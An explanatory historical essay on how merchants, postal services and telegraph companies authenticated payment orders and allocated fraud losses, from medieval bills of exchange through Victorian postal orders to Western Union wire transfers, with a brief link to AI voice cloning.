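# How banks, telegraph companies and postal systems rebuilt authentication after new media enabled fraud, and what this suggests for AI

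## What did people rely on to know who had sent a message?

Authentication means checking that a person, message or device is what it claims to be. For most of the history of commerce, people did this by eye and from memory. A merchant who received a letter ordering him to pay out money looked at the handwriting, signature and seal, considered whether he knew the sender, and waited for other letters that should confirm it. Post, telegraph, telephone and computer networks carried messages further and faster, but each weakened some of that evidence. Fraud followed, and postal systems, telegraph companies and banks had to build substitutes. Software that can imitate a voice, face or document now raises the same problem.

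### One letter, three questions

On 12 December 1399, the firm of Orlandini and Benizi in Bruges wrote to the Barcelona branch of the Tuscan merchant Francesco Datini's business. The letter ordered the branch to pay Domenico Sancio 600 écus, at 10 shillings and 5 pence of local money per écu (£312 10s in total), and to charge Orlandini and Benizi's account. *The Bill of Exchange, Draft, or Acceptance Bill*, a University of Toronto teaching text, reprints the letter. Such a letter is called a bill of exchange, a merchant's informal order to his agent in another city to pay a third person there. Jacopo Goscio bought the bill in Bruges and mailed it to Sancio, who presented it to Datini's firm.

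Before paying, the clerk in Barcelona had to know which Domenico Sancio the writers meant. This is identification, establishing which person or organisation someone is. He also had to judge whether Orlandini and Benizi had really written the letter and whether the man in front of him really was Sancio, which are both questions of authentication. Finally, he had to check authorisation, or permission to do a particular thing, which here meant whether Orlandini and Benizi could draw as much as 600 écus on this account. He needed both authentication and authorisation because a genuine letter could order more than the payer had agreed to cover, and a thief could forge a letter for an amount the account did cover. The clerk's firm was the relying party, the one that acts on a claim of identity and so has already paid out if the claim is false.

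Engineers now use some of these words more narrowly. NIST, the US standards agency, released the current version of its *SP 800-63 Digital Identity Guidelines* in July 2025. In the *Glossary*, NIST warns that many terms in the field lack a single, consistent definition, and it treats authentication as proof that a claimant controls something already tied to an account, such as a password. The broader sense fits the history better, because NIST's would exclude a clerk who recognised a correspondent's handwriting that nobody had enrolled beforehand.

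### The evidence on the desk

Merchants who wrote to each other constantly came to know each other's clerks by their handwriting. The Raab Collection's *1455*, a dealer's page, translates a Florentine business letter from that year. In it, the writers thank their correspondents for leaving future letters to the person who wrote the last one, because they were less used to the earlier handwriting and found it hard to read. They were complaining about legibility, but a reader who notices a change of clerk for that reason will also notice it when the letter asks for money.

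Handwriting was often a poor guide to the sender, because a clerk had written the letter for them. In *Two Letters, Two Hands, One Woman's Voice?*, Nuscis (2026) describes a letter that Datini received from his mother-in-law, Dianora Gherardini, in Avignon in June 1385. She was ill and too weak to hold a pen, and promised to write to her daughter in her own hand if her strength returned. Datini can have learned little about the sender from the handwriting, and must have relied on the letter's contents and how it reached him.

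To check a signature, the payer only has to compare a few strokes with those in earlier letters. A seal, an impression made in wax with an engraved die, spares him from comparing handwriting at all. Medieval Writing's *Acquittance of 1385* reproduces a sealed receipt that someone gave to the French king's paymaster for war service. The words fit the parchment so badly that, according to the site, a scribe may have written them in haste on a sheet prepared in advance. A seal is evidence that someone who had the die pressed it into the wax, but it is much weaker evidence of who that person was or who composed the text.

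A payer who knew the customer by sight hardly needed a document. Weissen (2024), in *Florentine Banks in Germany*, describes the Medici bank at the Council of Basel, a church assembly of the 1430s, paying its good customers' bills straight from their accounts. One entry charges the cardinal of Piacenza two florins for a painter. The bank seems to have acted on spoken instructions, and Weissen found no sign of cheques. A newcomer needed a letter of introduction from someone the bank knew. One man from Lübeck bought a bill for 100 florins payable in Basel but thought it would not be enough, so he asked his banker, Gherardo Bueri, to recommend him to Roberto Martelli of the Medici bank there for credit of 200 or 300 more. Martelli could rely on the letter without knowing the traveller, as long as he knew Bueri and was sure that the man holding the letter was the man Bueri had meant.

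The strictest check on a bill was a letter of advice, in which the drawer (the merchant giving the order) told the payer separately that a bill was on its way. Bolton and Guidi-Bruscoli (2021), in *‘Your flexible friend’*, studied the ledgers of the Borromei banks in Bruges and London for the late 1430s and found that bills and letters of advice were used together. The bill itself was a few lines of instructions that any competent scribe could have imitated. It was safe because copies went to the several parties and the bankers cultivated a network of correspondents whom they personally trusted.

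In the Barcelona example, the drawers gave the original to Goscio and mailed a copy directly to the payer, so Datini's firm could compare two papers that had travelled by different routes. Merchants also numbered the copies, and paying one cancelled the rest, which guarded against loss, theft and double payment. By 1684 a bill from Livorno on Amsterdam carried the words "as per advice", which referred the payer to the other letter. A forger therefore had to get both letters right. Slow payment also helped, because it left time for a third letter to arrive and contradict them. The Barcelona firm accepted the bill, meaning it wrote a promise to pay on it, thirty days after its date and paid a month after that.

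### Who lost when the signature was false

Some forgeries got through anyway, and the courts then had to choose between two people whom the forger had deceived. The leading English case is *Price v Neal*, which the Court of King's Bench decided in 1762. *Contracting Around Finality* (Grengs and Adams, 2005) sets out the facts. John Price of London held money for Benjamin Sutton. A man called Lee forged two bills in Sutton's name, dated from Leicester in November 1760 and February 1761, each ordering Price to pay £40. Edward Neale (the law reports drop the final e) bought both in good faith and for full value. Price paid the first. He accepted the second, Neale bought it relying on that acceptance, and Price paid it too. After the forgeries were discovered, Lee was hanged for them, and Price sued Neale to recover the money, arguing that he had paid by mistake.

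Price lost the case. Lord Mansfield held that Price had to satisfy himself that the handwriting was Sutton's before he accepted or paid a bill, and that Neale had no duty to inquire. Price had even encouraged Neale to take the second bill by paying the first without hesitation. Even if nobody had been careless, Mansfield saw no reason to shift the loss "from one innocent man upon another innocent man". Both forged bills contained the phrase "as advised by", which seems to refer to a letter of advice. Nothing in Grengs and Adams's account of the case suggests that Price looked for one.

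Later authorities state the holding the same way. *Price v. Neal Under the N. I. L*, a 1930 Michigan Law Review article, says that someone who pays a forged bill drawn on him cannot recover the money, whether or not he accepted the bill first. In 1871 the New York Court of Appeals applied the rule in *Nat'l Park Bank v. Ninth Nat'l Bank*, where a forger had taken a genuine bank draft, rubbed out the cashier's signature and the amount, and written new ones on the same paper. Although the paper was genuine, the bank that paid bore the loss because it was "presumed to know the handwriting of his correspondent".

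Lawyers have never quite agreed on why the payer should bear the loss from a forged signature. The obvious explanation is that the payer could have compared the signature with others and the buyer of the bill could not. Woodward, in *The Law of Quasi Contracts*, reports an objection by the legal scholar James Barr Ames that if carelessness were the reason, a payer who proved he had been careful should avoid the loss, but the courts would probably not allow this. Woodward cites an 1879 Maryland decision in which the court said that a bank paying a forged cheque bears the loss however cautious it was, so long as its depositor was not at fault.

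Another explanation is that payments needed to be final, because bills passed through many hands and trade would suffer if a payment could be undone months later. The drafters of the Uniform Commercial Code, the model law behind American cheque rules, preferred this explanation and called it "less fictional" than the one about handwriting. Rogers offers a third in *The Basic Principle of Loss Allocation for Unauthorized Checks*, arguing that the providers of a payment system, rather than its users, should bear losses that nobody could have prevented.

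Rogers's principle better explains why the rule is so strict, but the handwriting theory explains where the rule stops. The courts did not extend it to a forged indorsement (the signature on the back by which one holder passes a bill to the next), so in those cases the payer could normally recover the money. The payer had usually never seen the indorser's handwriting, while whoever took the bill from the indorser could have asked who he was. There were exceptions. In the U.S. Supreme Court case *Hortsman v. Henshaw* (1850), for example, the drawers themselves had put a bill into circulation with the payees' indorsement already forged on it, and the payer could not reclaim the money from an honest holder.

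The payer also could not simply pass the loss back to the customer whose name had been forged. *The Cheque as a Mandate to the Banker* (1967), an article in the Malaya Law Review, says that even a negligent customer did not have to bear the loss from a forged cheque, unless his own conduct barred him from pleading the forgery. American law became harder on careless customers, who can lose some or all of their claim.

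The rule assumes a signature that the payer can check, so it fits badly where there is no signature. American payees began preparing drafts marked "no signature required", and the newer rules for these drafts put the loss on the bank that takes the draft from the payee. *Is It Time for New Rules?* (Hughes, 2008) connects the change with the idea that losses should fall on whoever can avoid them most cheaply.

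### How a new medium breaks the check

Handwriting, delivery delays, a familiar carrier and the small number of people likely to write all helped to authenticate a letter. These were ordinary features of sending letters that nobody had designed for security. A new medium can lack them, and so weaken authentication without anyone intending it.

The simplest way a new medium can weaken authentication is by removing a cue that people used to identify the sender. A telegram, for example, arrived without the sender's handwriting, so the recipient had no handwriting to check. When a cue is removed, the recipient can at least see that it is missing.

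The danger is greater when a cue remains in use but becomes easy to copy. The forger in the New York case needed a real draft and a good deal of skill, and had to repeat the work for each draft, so the labour was part of the protection. If anyone can reproduce a signature or a letterhead with very little effort, it is weak evidence of who sent the message, yet people who learned to trust it when copying was hard may go on trusting it for years.

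A medium can also let strangers reach one another. The surviving Borromei ledgers contain some 23,000 transactions but only about 750 clients, many of whom dealt with the bank regularly. When anyone who can pay the postage can send a message, most senders will be people the recipient has never met. Even a genuine signature that no one could forge proves nothing to a recipient who has no earlier specimen to compare it with.

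### Five kinds of repair

One repair is the shared secret, information that only the two parties should know. The sender shows that he has it, as banks later did by adding test words to their telegrams. The modern version is the message authentication code, a short value computed from the message and a secret key, which fails to match if anyone alters the message. NIST points out that such a code cannot settle a later dispute about authorship. Both sides hold the same key, so either could have produced the code. A digital signature avoids this problem because the signer makes it with a private key and anyone can check it with the matching public key. A more basic limit of shared secrets is that two strangers do not have one.

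Second-channel confirmation means checking a message by a route other than the one it arrived on. The letter of advice did this for bills of exchange. The check works only if the second route is independent, because a thief who controls both routes can confirm his own fraudulent order.

Strangers can also deal with each other through an issued credential, which is evidence of identity or authority given to a person or machine, such as a passbook, a card or a digital certificate. Whoever relies on the credential then needs to know only the issuer, just as Martelli needed to know only Bueri. The weak points are then the issuer's own checks and theft of the credential.

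If a network is closed to outsiders, the arrival of a message is itself evidence that a member sent it. The Italian bankers' circle of correspondents was an informal network of this kind. A closed network also excludes honest strangers, unless a member acts for them.

The remaining repair is a liability rule, such as the one in *Price v Neal*, which doesn't authenticate anything but decides, in law or in a contract, who bears the loss from a fraud. It affects fraud only indirectly, by giving whoever expects to bear the loss a reason to buy or build the other safeguards. That incentive helps only to the extent that they can do something about the fraud, and Rogers's argument starts from losses that nobody could have prevented.

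### The insider

These safeguards are aimed mainly at outsiders. A dishonest clerk in the Bruges office of Orlandini and Benizi could get around them. He writes the firm's letters, so the handwriting would be right. He knows which houses will pay on the firm's order, how much they will pay, and when the post leaves. He could write a false bill and a matching letter of advice to confirm it. A shared secret would not stop him if he needed to know it for his work, nor would a credential he kept in his desk or a closed network he was already inside. A check on origin would not detect the fraud, because the message would come from the firm even though the firm had not authorised it.

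Confirming a message through a second channel can still catch a dishonest insider, provided the query reaches someone else in the firm who is not his accomplice. Requiring two signatures works on the same principle, by preventing one person from acting alone. But one signatory is often the person best placed to forge the other's signature. *The Cheque as a Mandate to the Banker* describes this risk for trustees and partners who share an account, where one signs his own name and forges the other's, and the bank pays.

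## How did the post make it safe to send money to a stranger?

The merchants who paid each other by bill of exchange had correspondents who knew their handwriting. A soldier sending part of his pay to his mother had no such network, so he put banknotes in an envelope. Some people hid coins in the sealing wax. Others cut a banknote in two and posted the halves separately, so a thief had to steal both letters. *The Duty of Government* (Shaw, 2025) describes these tricks in nineteenth-century America, where the postal reformer Pliny Miles estimated in 1855 that $100 million a year went through the mail. In 1863 a Union private's letter reached his mother without the $14 he had put in it, and Brooklyn's postmaster acknowledged about 30 similar complaints a week.

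Congress introduced registered mail for letters in 1855. For an extra fee, the post office gave a letter special handling, but the cash was still in the envelope for anyone who opened it. The fee suited businesses better than families, and registration probably helped dishonest clerks see which letters were worth stealing. Shaw cites a history of the service's early failure called "Holding a Light for the Depredator". In Britain, the economist Jevons complained in an 1880 essay in *Methods of Social Reform and Other Papers* that the Post Office offered no more than £2 when its own staff lost or stole a registered letter.

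### An order and an advice

Money orders let people send money without putting cash in the mail. British Post Office clerks started the service in 1792 as a private business. In an early notice, the General Post Office's *Money letters. Money orders. Regulations*, they offered to send up to five guineas (£5 5s) for a fee of fourpence or sixpence in the pound, and guaranteed that the money would arrive safely. The government took over the business in 1838, before the Money Orders Act of 1848.

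By Jevons's time, the sender went to a money order office, filled in a form, chose the office where the payee would collect, and handed over the money. The clerk gave the sender an order to post to the payee, and sent a separate note of the transaction, called an advice, straight to the paying office. The payee took the order to that office, signed it and named the sender. The postmaster compared these details with the advice and paid if they matched. If the advice had not arrived, the payee had to come back another day.

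The advice served the same purpose as the merchant's letter of advice, except that the post office wrote it and the customer never handled it. A thief who stole a letter containing a genuine order still had to name the sender to cash it. The paying office would have no advice for a made-up order, so a forger had to forge that too and slip it into the mail to the right office. Raising the amount on a genuine order didn't work if the advice showed the true amount.

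The Spectator reviewed the system in 1877, after an official inquiry, and reported that only one order in 100,000 was lost through theft or negligence. Thieves never presented about a thousand of the orders they stole each year, mostly because they could not answer the routine question "Who sent this order?" The sender's name was therefore a shared secret, though a poor one, since people tended to sign the letter enclosing the order. The magazine thought the plan would be almost perfect if senders stopped signing these letters.

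The advice was a letter, and before 1840 its postage could add about a shilling to the customer's bill. Dickens Journals Online's *Post-Office Money-Orders*, an article from Charles Dickens's magazine *Household Words*, credits the penny post with making the service popular. The number of orders rose from 188,000 in 1840 to 4.44 million in 1850. Cheaper postage for advices was not the only cause, because the Post Office had also cut its commission at about the same time. But the second-channel check had protected very few people when many could not afford it.

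An American official's report described the British money order system in 1841, but Lincoln did not sign the law creating an American one until 17 May 1864. According to Shaw, the main obstacle was southern members of Congress's fear that new services would lose money and endanger their region's unprofitable mail routes. Secession removed those members from Congress, and the war left many soldiers with pay to send home. Sales began on 1 November 1864, with a limit of $30 per order and fees of 10 to 20 cents. The issuing postmaster sent the paying office a separate form with the amount and the recipient's name, and the office did not pay without it.

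The American order did not carry the payee's name, which appeared only on the advice. This would have stopped someone who found a loose order in the street, but a thief who took the order out of the mail normally had the envelope too, with the payee's name and address on the front. Bruyer (1973), in *A Forgotten Chapter*, is therefore too generous in calling the precaution foolproof on the grounds that a thief would not know whom to impersonate.

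In 1867 the *Brooklyn Daily Eagle* said that small sums could now travel with "almost absolute safety", though this was praise rather than a count of losses. Customers evidently agreed, since they bought 74,277 domestic money orders in 1865 and 53.7 million in 1905.

The comparison of order and advice had two weak points. One was that people treated the order as money before anyone had compared it with the advice. In 1892 an MP told the Commons that Alexander Cairns of Auckland had cashed £85 of London money orders for their payee. According to the MP's question in Hansard, the record of British parliamentary debates, the local postmaster had told Cairns that the orders were "as safe as the Bank of England" but that he could not pay them until the advice came. Meanwhile the sender withdrew the money in London, and Cairns lost what he had advanced.

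The other risk was that a thief might get both papers. A Victorian detective story on Dickens Journals Online, which may be pure fiction, describes such a theft. A man posing as a Post Office inspector visits a village sub-postmaster, says that head office is changing its system, and leaves with a stock of blank orders and blank advices. He posts the forged advices to London, and he and a partner cash 57 orders for £10 each in a single day. Every order matches its advice, and the fraud is discovered because another postmaster notices that a tiny office has suddenly issued many large orders.

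### Orders without an advice

The clerical work for these checks cost about threepence an order, and the Post Office lost money on half the orders it issued. George Chetwynd, its Receiver and Accountant-General, proposed a note for small fixed sums that would need no application form and no advice. According to The Spectator, most of the experts who testified about the advice warned that abolishing it would allow many more thefts to succeed. Even the Postmaster General who favoured trying the new note admitted that it would be less secure than a money order.

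The Post Office went ahead and began selling postal orders on 1 January 1881 (The Postal Museum, *Happy 140th birthday to the postal order*, 2021). The scheme that Jevons examined offered orders for fixed sums between one shilling and £1, with blanks for the payee's name and the paying office. By 1885 the public was buying over 25 million a year, according to the archive catalogue AIM25.

The Post Office checked that an order was genuine but did little to check who was presenting it. In February 1881 an MP asked how it identified a stranger who presented an order. The Postmaster General, Henry Fawcett, replied, according to Hansard, that the postmaster checked that the order looked genuine, was payable at his office and had a payee's name filled in. The person presenting it then signed his own name, "whether he is the payee or not".

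The law required the buyer to write in the payee's name before parting with the order. Gladstone, then prime minister, defended this rule in 1880 by arguing that a thief would have to forge a signature, which people regarded as a very serious crime. But John Henniker Heaton, an MP who campaigned against blank orders for years, told the Commons that people generally left the name blank, and almost always did for small sums (Hansard, *Postal orders*).

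Jevons had read the draft regulations before the orders went on sale, and clause 16 astonished him most. It ended the Post Office's liability for an order once any officer had paid it, despite any forgery, fraud, mistake or breach of the Post Office's own regulations, and "notwithstanding anything whatsoever". By contrast, bankers and carriers were legally liable for their negligence, and the clerks of the 1790s had guaranteed delivery with their own money.

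He also predicted that postmen would learn to detect which letters held orders and steal them, or would simply steal letters sent to firms that received many small payments. Since the orders came only in fixed sums, customers would add postage stamps to make up the odd pence, and a thief could use those too. A cheque was safer because it was usually for an odd amount, went back to the bank for checking within days, and could be crossed so that only a bank could collect it. Customers could register the letter, but that would be almost as expensive and troublesome as using an old-fashioned money order, so they would have no reason to use the new kind.

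Jevons was hardly neutral. He admired the Cheque Bank, a private company that sold small cheques to the public, and he thought the state should stay out of banking. His main objection was that the Post Office would be issuing paper money without a reserve. But he was right about the theft. In May 1892 the Postmaster General, Sir James Fergusson, told the Commons that there had been 2,326 cases of forgery and fraudulent negotiation of postal orders in one year, many involving several orders, according to Hansard. Courts had convicted 36 Post Office employees that year of stealing or passing them, and thieves looking for orders also stole and destroyed large numbers of other letters.

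Annual sales were between 25 million, the 1885 figure, and 60 million, which Heaton later quoted, so there was roughly one case for every 11,000 to 26,000 orders. The old money order had lost one in 100,000. The exact ratio between the two rates means little, because they count different things and are some fifteen years apart, but the difference is in the direction the experts had predicted.

Outsiders also committed fraud by altering orders. Post Office fraud files that begin in 1898 record many orders for 4 shillings that forgers had changed to 14. Some forgers bought small orders in towns from London to York, removed the writing with chemicals, wrote in larger sums and spent the orders in shops. The paying office received no separate advice of the amount, so its only evidence of the true sum was the order that the forger had altered.

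### Who had a reason to fix it

Under *Price v Neal*, a payer who honoured a forged bill bore the loss, which gave him a reason to check the signature carefully. Clause 16 removed that reason for the Post Office. If a postman stole a £1 order and cashed it, the Post Office paid out the £1 it had taken in, and the customer lost £1. Under Rogers's principle that the provider of a payment system should bear the losses, the Post Office would have borne that loss instead.

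An altered or counterfeit order could make the Post Office pay out money it had never received, which probably helps explain which safeguards it cared about. It printed the orders on special Bank of England paper that was a felony to imitate. When thieves stole blank forms from a London office in January 1892 and completed them with a forged signature and date stamp, the Post Office quickly warned its paying offices, and several refused payment. The shopkeepers who had already accepted the orders got nothing. In Hansard's *Stolen postal orders*, Fergusson explained that they had taken the orders from strangers at their own risk.

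The Post Office did make one change for the customer's benefit in 1892, when it began refusing orders presented through banks unless they carried a payee's name. Fergusson was not worried about misspelled names, because he thought the spelling mattered less than "the clue obtained". According to Hansard, his successor said the following year that the latest regulations had made stolen orders harder to pass, but he had no figures to prove it. Nobody could count the thefts, because the owners of stolen packets did not always ask for them.

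As a further safeguard, Heaton proposed a counterfoil, a slip with the order's number, amount and issuing office that the buyer would tear off and keep. A customer who knew the number could at least report it, though that might not have been enough. In 1894 an MP told the Commons that two orders had vanished between Colchester and Brentwood, gave their numbers, and asked whether the Post Office would trace them or stop payment. According to Hansard, the minister told him to raise the matter by letter.

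The government rejected counterfoils in February 1896 because they would have required larger paper and expensive new machinery, according to Hansard. Heaton asked the next month whether the machinery would cost more than prosecuting one postal worker for theft, and Hansard shows that Robert Hanbury, who answered for the Post Office, declined to discuss the question. An 1894 pamphlet printed in Leith contains a similar complaint, that the Post Office had turned down a plan for safer orders by James Scott, a former Edinburgh postal clerk.

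Heaton also proposed the *mandat-carte*, which Germany and Switzerland used. The sender bought a kind of postcard marked with the sum, and the postman delivered the card and the cash together to the payee's door, so no one could steal a card from the mail and cash it at a counter. The system still relied on the postman to be honest and to give the money to the right person at the address. Hanbury doubted the system stopped all fraud, and said Britain could not impose the conditions that came with it.

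The United States had meanwhile accepted much the same trade-off as Britain. In 1883 Congress authorised a postal note for sums under $5, payable to whoever presented it and issued without an advice. Bruyer reproduces the prototype, which carried a warning that the department would consider no further claim once it had paid the note, "by whomsoever presented". The Americans took more care over the amount, which the clerk was to punch into the paper with a conductor's ticket punch.

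American money orders again have something like the advice, a way to check an order with its issuer. The U.S. Postal Inspection Service's *How to Spot a Fake* (2025) describes the version released in February 2025, which has a QR code linking to a website where anyone can check an order's status by entering three pieces of information. A shopkeeper can now do this before handing over the goods, which the London shopkeepers of 1892 could not easily do. The Washington Times (2025) reported that the US Treasury's financial crimes unit estimated 14,920 money order frauds in 2024, the year before the new version appeared. That is about one for every 3,900 orders issued that year.

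### Punishment in place of checking

States had punished mail theft severely long before they had money orders. A British Act of 1765 made it a capital crime. *A Brief History of Investigations, Prosecutions and Security in Royal Mail* describes the case of Arthur Bailey, who was hanged in 1811 for stealing a letter that contained bills of exchange, one of which he had cashed with a forged endorsement. The US Post Office formed its own police force, the forerunner of today's postal inspectors, in 1840. When thieves began copying mailbag keys in the 1850s, Congress set a penalty of ten years in prison for anyone involved in making the copies.

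With money orders, authentication usually stopped a thief from getting the money, and the threat of prison was a further deterrent. Postal orders relied much more on punishment. Gladstone argued for including the payee's name because thieves would fear a forgery charge, and Fergusson valued the name as a lead for detectives. Soon after postal orders went on sale, the Post Office reorganised its Missing Letter Branch as the Confidential Enquiry Branch, whose officers posted trap letters to catch thieving staff. The branch had grown by 13 per cent by 1886, partly because of postal orders.

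It is hard to say whether this worked. Heaton claimed in 1896 that blank orders were driving up dishonesty in the service. Hanbury replied, in an exchange recorded in Hansard, that convictions for theft had fallen from one for every 1,450 employees in 1890 to one for every 1,600 in 1894. Hansard's *Post office thefts* puts the 1895 figure at about one in 2,500. But a fall in convictions could mean either less theft or worse detection. Punishment did not deter everyone. Albert Ernest Davies, a habitual offender in the Post Office's fraud files, served sentences ranging from 18 months' hard labour to eight years' penal servitude for order frauds, and quickly resumed the frauds on his release.

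Authentication made sure that a money order reached the right payee, but it could not protect the sender if that payee was a swindler. The *Household Words* article on Dickens Journals Online makes fun of the people who queued to send money orders to advertisers of hair restorers, racing tips and character readings from handwriting. One advertiser, a "great philanthropist" who "lives retired behind initials", was sent seven shillings and sixpence.

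The law added a protection that comparing papers could not provide. In 1872 Congress made it a federal crime to use the mail to carry out a scheme to defraud. It also let the Postmaster General return registered letters to their senders and block money order payments when he was satisfied that the addressee was running such a scheme, and in 1895 it extended the power to ordinary letters. Officials could act before a conviction, so they could save money that a later prosecution might never recover. The power worked because a swindler had to give people a name and address to receive their money, though he could start again under new ones.

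## How did telegraph companies decide whom to pay?

Someone who received a telegram had only a clerk's transcription, whereas a postmaster who paid a money order had the order itself in his hand. The sender wrote or dictated a message at one office, an operator signalled it along the wire, and an operator at the far end wrote it out, so any handwriting or signature stayed at the first office. In the 1860s Giovanni Caselli's pantelegraph, an early fax machine, reproduced signatures over ordinary telegraph lines, but it was slow, and nearly all telegrams still carried only words.

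Copying also introduced mistakes. In December 1915 Clara Greer paid Western Union, the American telegraph company, to send $175 from Baltimore to her husband John in Newcastle, New South Wales. By the time the order reached Sydney, "Greer" had become "Green", and a man called John Green collected the money. Mrs Greer could still tell from the handwriting on the signed receipt that it was not her husband's, but the company showed it to her about two weeks after she had sent the money, too late to stop the payment. In *Greer v. Western Union Telegraph Co* (1923), the Supreme Court of Maryland found no negligence on the company's own lines, which ended at San Francisco.

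### Early telegraph frauds

Telegraph fraud is older than the electric telegraph. France had an optical telegraph, a chain of towers whose operators relayed signals by sight, which only the state could use. Schneier's *1834* (2018) describes how the Blanc brothers, who traded government bonds in Bordeaux, used it to get news of the Paris market before the mail coach arrived. They bribed an operator at Tours to insert a false character showing which way prices had moved, followed by the code for a backspace. The clerk at the end of the line left both out of the finished message, but a former operator watching a tower outside Bordeaux through a telescope had already read the false character. According to a reader's comment on Schneier's page, based on a newspaper report of the trial, an accomplice in Paris sent the news to Tours by posting parcels of gloves, socks or neckties, with the type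 of clothing showing whether prices were rising or falling.

The scheme lasted from 1834 until 1836, when the operator at Tours fell ill and told a friend about it. The court could not convict the brothers because no law covered what they had done. France passed one in 1837. According to the Musée de La Poste, the French postal museum, it punished unauthorised signalling with a month to a year in prison and a fine of 1,000 to 10,000 francs. The law gave the state a monopoly on signalling, but it did not make bribed operators easier to detect.

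Once the electric telegraph opened to the public, anyone could use it to send false news. *Communications Technology, Crime, and Regulation* (Dickinson, 2024) traces the resulting frauds through British newspapers and the Post Office archives. In 1848 someone sent false telegrams reporting that France had declared war on Austria, that the Emperor of Russia was dead and that Rothschild's bank in Paris had failed, and prices on the London Stock Exchange moved sharply. Traders could lose money by acting on false news or by waiting to check news that proved true. The Home Secretary, Sir George Grey, told the Commons that the government could not prevent such frauds but would probably catch the culprits.

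Other swindlers chose one victim at a time. Solicitors received telegrams, apparently from a client or another firm, asking them to give cash to a caller and promising repayment by that evening's post. They discovered the fraud after writing to confirm that they had paid. Railway officials received a telegram about a lost purse, and soon a well-dressed passenger came in to ask about it and borrow some money. Senders paid by the word, so a brief demand for money did not look odd. Dickinson found that private individuals, often women at home alone, seemed to fall for these telegrams less often than businesses did, largely because they checked before paying, although newspapers may have been selective about which cases they printed.

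People were probably less likely to check when they were frightened. Newspapers warned of "the accident fraud", in which railwaymen's wives received telegrams saying that their husbands had been hurt and needed money to get home or to hospital. Swindlers now use cloned voices to tell the same story. A few facts about the victim were enough to make a request believable. *Forged Telegrams* (Wairarapa Daily Times, 1904) reported that William Luby got £2 from an acquaintance called Killean by signing a telegram with the name of another young man he knew. Luby then learned that Killean had left a Dunedin hotel without paying, and telegraphed for that money in the hotelkeeper's name. Killean ignored the first demand but paid when Luby sent a second, threatening legal proceedings.

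Bookmakers took bets by telegram and treated the time the telegraph office recorded on the message as proof that the customer had placed the bet before the race. Betting frauds relied on this time, which telegraph clerks could falsify. Dickinson describes a clerk who, in a case reported in 1900, brought to work a betting message with the horse's name left blank. When the result came in, he added the winner and recorded the message as arriving at the moment of the race. The next day he slipped the form in among the previous day's and renumbered the others to fit.

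Once customers could get race results by telephone, they found a way to backdate bets without a clerk's knowing help. They handed in several long telegrams, followed by a short one placing a bet. While the operator was busy sending the long ones, they learned the winner by telephone, returned to the counter and asked to correct a mistake in the bet. The clerk changed the horse but usually left the original time on the form.

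### Who checked the sender?

Telegraph companies did not always know who had sent a telegram, though the recipient might reasonably have supposed they did. In February 1902 a caller telephoned the Western Union operator at Denison, Iowa, and dictated a message to the Bank of Havelock promising that the Bank of Denison would pay a $3,500 draft from a man named Barnes. The Bank of Havelock had a mortgage on cattle that Barnes had bought, and it gave him the cattle because of the telegram. The Bank of Denison then refused to pay. The operator had not recognised the caller's voice and did not think it was that of the bank's cashier, whom he knew.

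On these facts, the federal Court of Appeals for the Eighth Circuit held in *Bank of Havelock v. Western Union Telegraph Co* (1905) that an operator had no duty to find out who was sending a message unless something would have made an ordinarily cautious person suspicious. Judge Sanborn's main reason was speed, to which he thought "all other considerations are subordinate" in telegraphy. He pointed out that companies had never had to check the signatures on written messages, so he saw no reason to make them check voices. He also argued that an operator who presumed callers were dishonest would have to presume the same of anyone who vouched for them, and would never finish investigating. But a single telegram to the Bank of Denison would have shown whether the first message was genuine, because the bank itself would have replied.

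Courts held the company responsible when its staff had ignored a reason for suspicion. In *Strause et al. v. Western Union Tel. Co* (1877), a federal court in Indiana decided that a company was liable for negligently delivering forged telegrams. In another case about Barnes, which the Michigan Supreme Court quoted in *Marab v. Western Union Telegraph Co* (1911), the operator knew that the caller was either the Bank of Denison's cashier or Barnes himself, but not which. The judges thought a jury could reasonably find the operator careless. In 1924 Western Union had to defend its handling of a telegram that authorised a $2,500 payment and had a typewritten signature. The company said that it often accepted such messages from strangers, but the Court of Civil Appeals of Texas (1924) found fault with the custom itself.

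### Sending money by wire

Western Union dates its money transfer service to 1871. A customer paid in cash at one office, and the company telegraphed another office to pay the same sum to someone there. As with a postal money order, the paying office received instructions from the sending office, but the payee had no document to check against them.

The company sent those instructions in code. In *Secret codes that kept transactions safe*, Wells Fargo describes using codes to protect its own telegraph transfers in the 1800s. The Indiana Court of Appeals reproduced a Western Union transfer from July 1918 in *Western Union Telegraph Co. v. Lapenna* (1921). The message began with "Affirm", which stood for the date, and gave the amount, $176, as "Mainor mackle". The last word, "Caution", meant that the payee could identify himself with letters, bank books or receipts. If it had been "vigilant",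 someone would have had to identify him in person.

Such a code made it harder for an outsider to forge an instruction to pay, but in the usual fraud the instruction was genuine. A swindler telegraphed for money in someone else's name, the victim sent it, and the swindler collected it at the office. The British Post Office's question about who had sent the money was useless against him, because he had requested it himself and knew the sender and the amount.

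A clerk could catch an impostor only by asking something that the real payee would know and the impostor would not. The sender was the best person to supply such a question, called a test question, along with its answer. The clerk could then put it to whoever came for the money.

Judge Manning of the Supreme Court of Alabama described much the same idea in *Western Union Telegraph Co. v. Meyer* in 1878. A man in Cincinnati had telegraphed for money as "Max Reis", and Meyer, who had a nephew of that name, sent him $40 from Selma, Alabama. Manning gave arguments for both sides. In Meyer's favour, the company could easily have telegraphed its Selma office for details about the nephew and used them to question the man. Since the company had asked Meyer nothing, he could suppose it had all the information it wanted. He might also have presumed that someone the company knew had vouched for the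 man. In the company's favour, strict checks could leave an honest traveller stranded in a strange city without help from home, and Meyer could have found out for himself whether the telegram was genuine.

So each side had relied on the other to check. Manning was "strongly inclined" to hold the company liable, but he deferred to his colleagues, and Meyer lost his $40. His colleagues thought the company had no right to refuse to pay the man who had sent the telegram when nothing about him seemed suspicious.

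### The clause on the form

Western Union also printed a waiver on its order form that let it pay someone who could not prove his identity. Over about twenty years, the company changed what happened if the sender did nothing. On the 1909 form, which the Michigan Supreme Court reproduced, the sender could sign beside the letter C to authorise payment, at his own risk, to whoever the company's agent believed was the payee, or beside V to insist on positive evidence of identity. The letters evidently stood for "caution" and "vigilant".

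By 1918 the form had only one place to sign, and signing there waived positive identification. A customer who wanted the stricter check left the line blank. By 1928 the company had reversed the default. The form now began, "Positive evidence of personal identity is not to be required from the payee", and the sender bore the risk unless he signed a separate request for identification. The change mattered because many senders never read the form. In several of the lawsuits, a clerk had filled it in and signed the customer's name.

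### Elmer Kidd's army papers

The Alabama Court of Appeals considered the newer wording in *Western Union Telegraph Co. v. Kidd* (1928). A couple in Jasper, Alabama, had received two telegrams from Oakland, California, in the name of their son, Elmer M. Kidd, one asking for $62.77 and the other for $75. The father paid both sums to Western Union, on different dates, for transfer to Elmer in Oakland.

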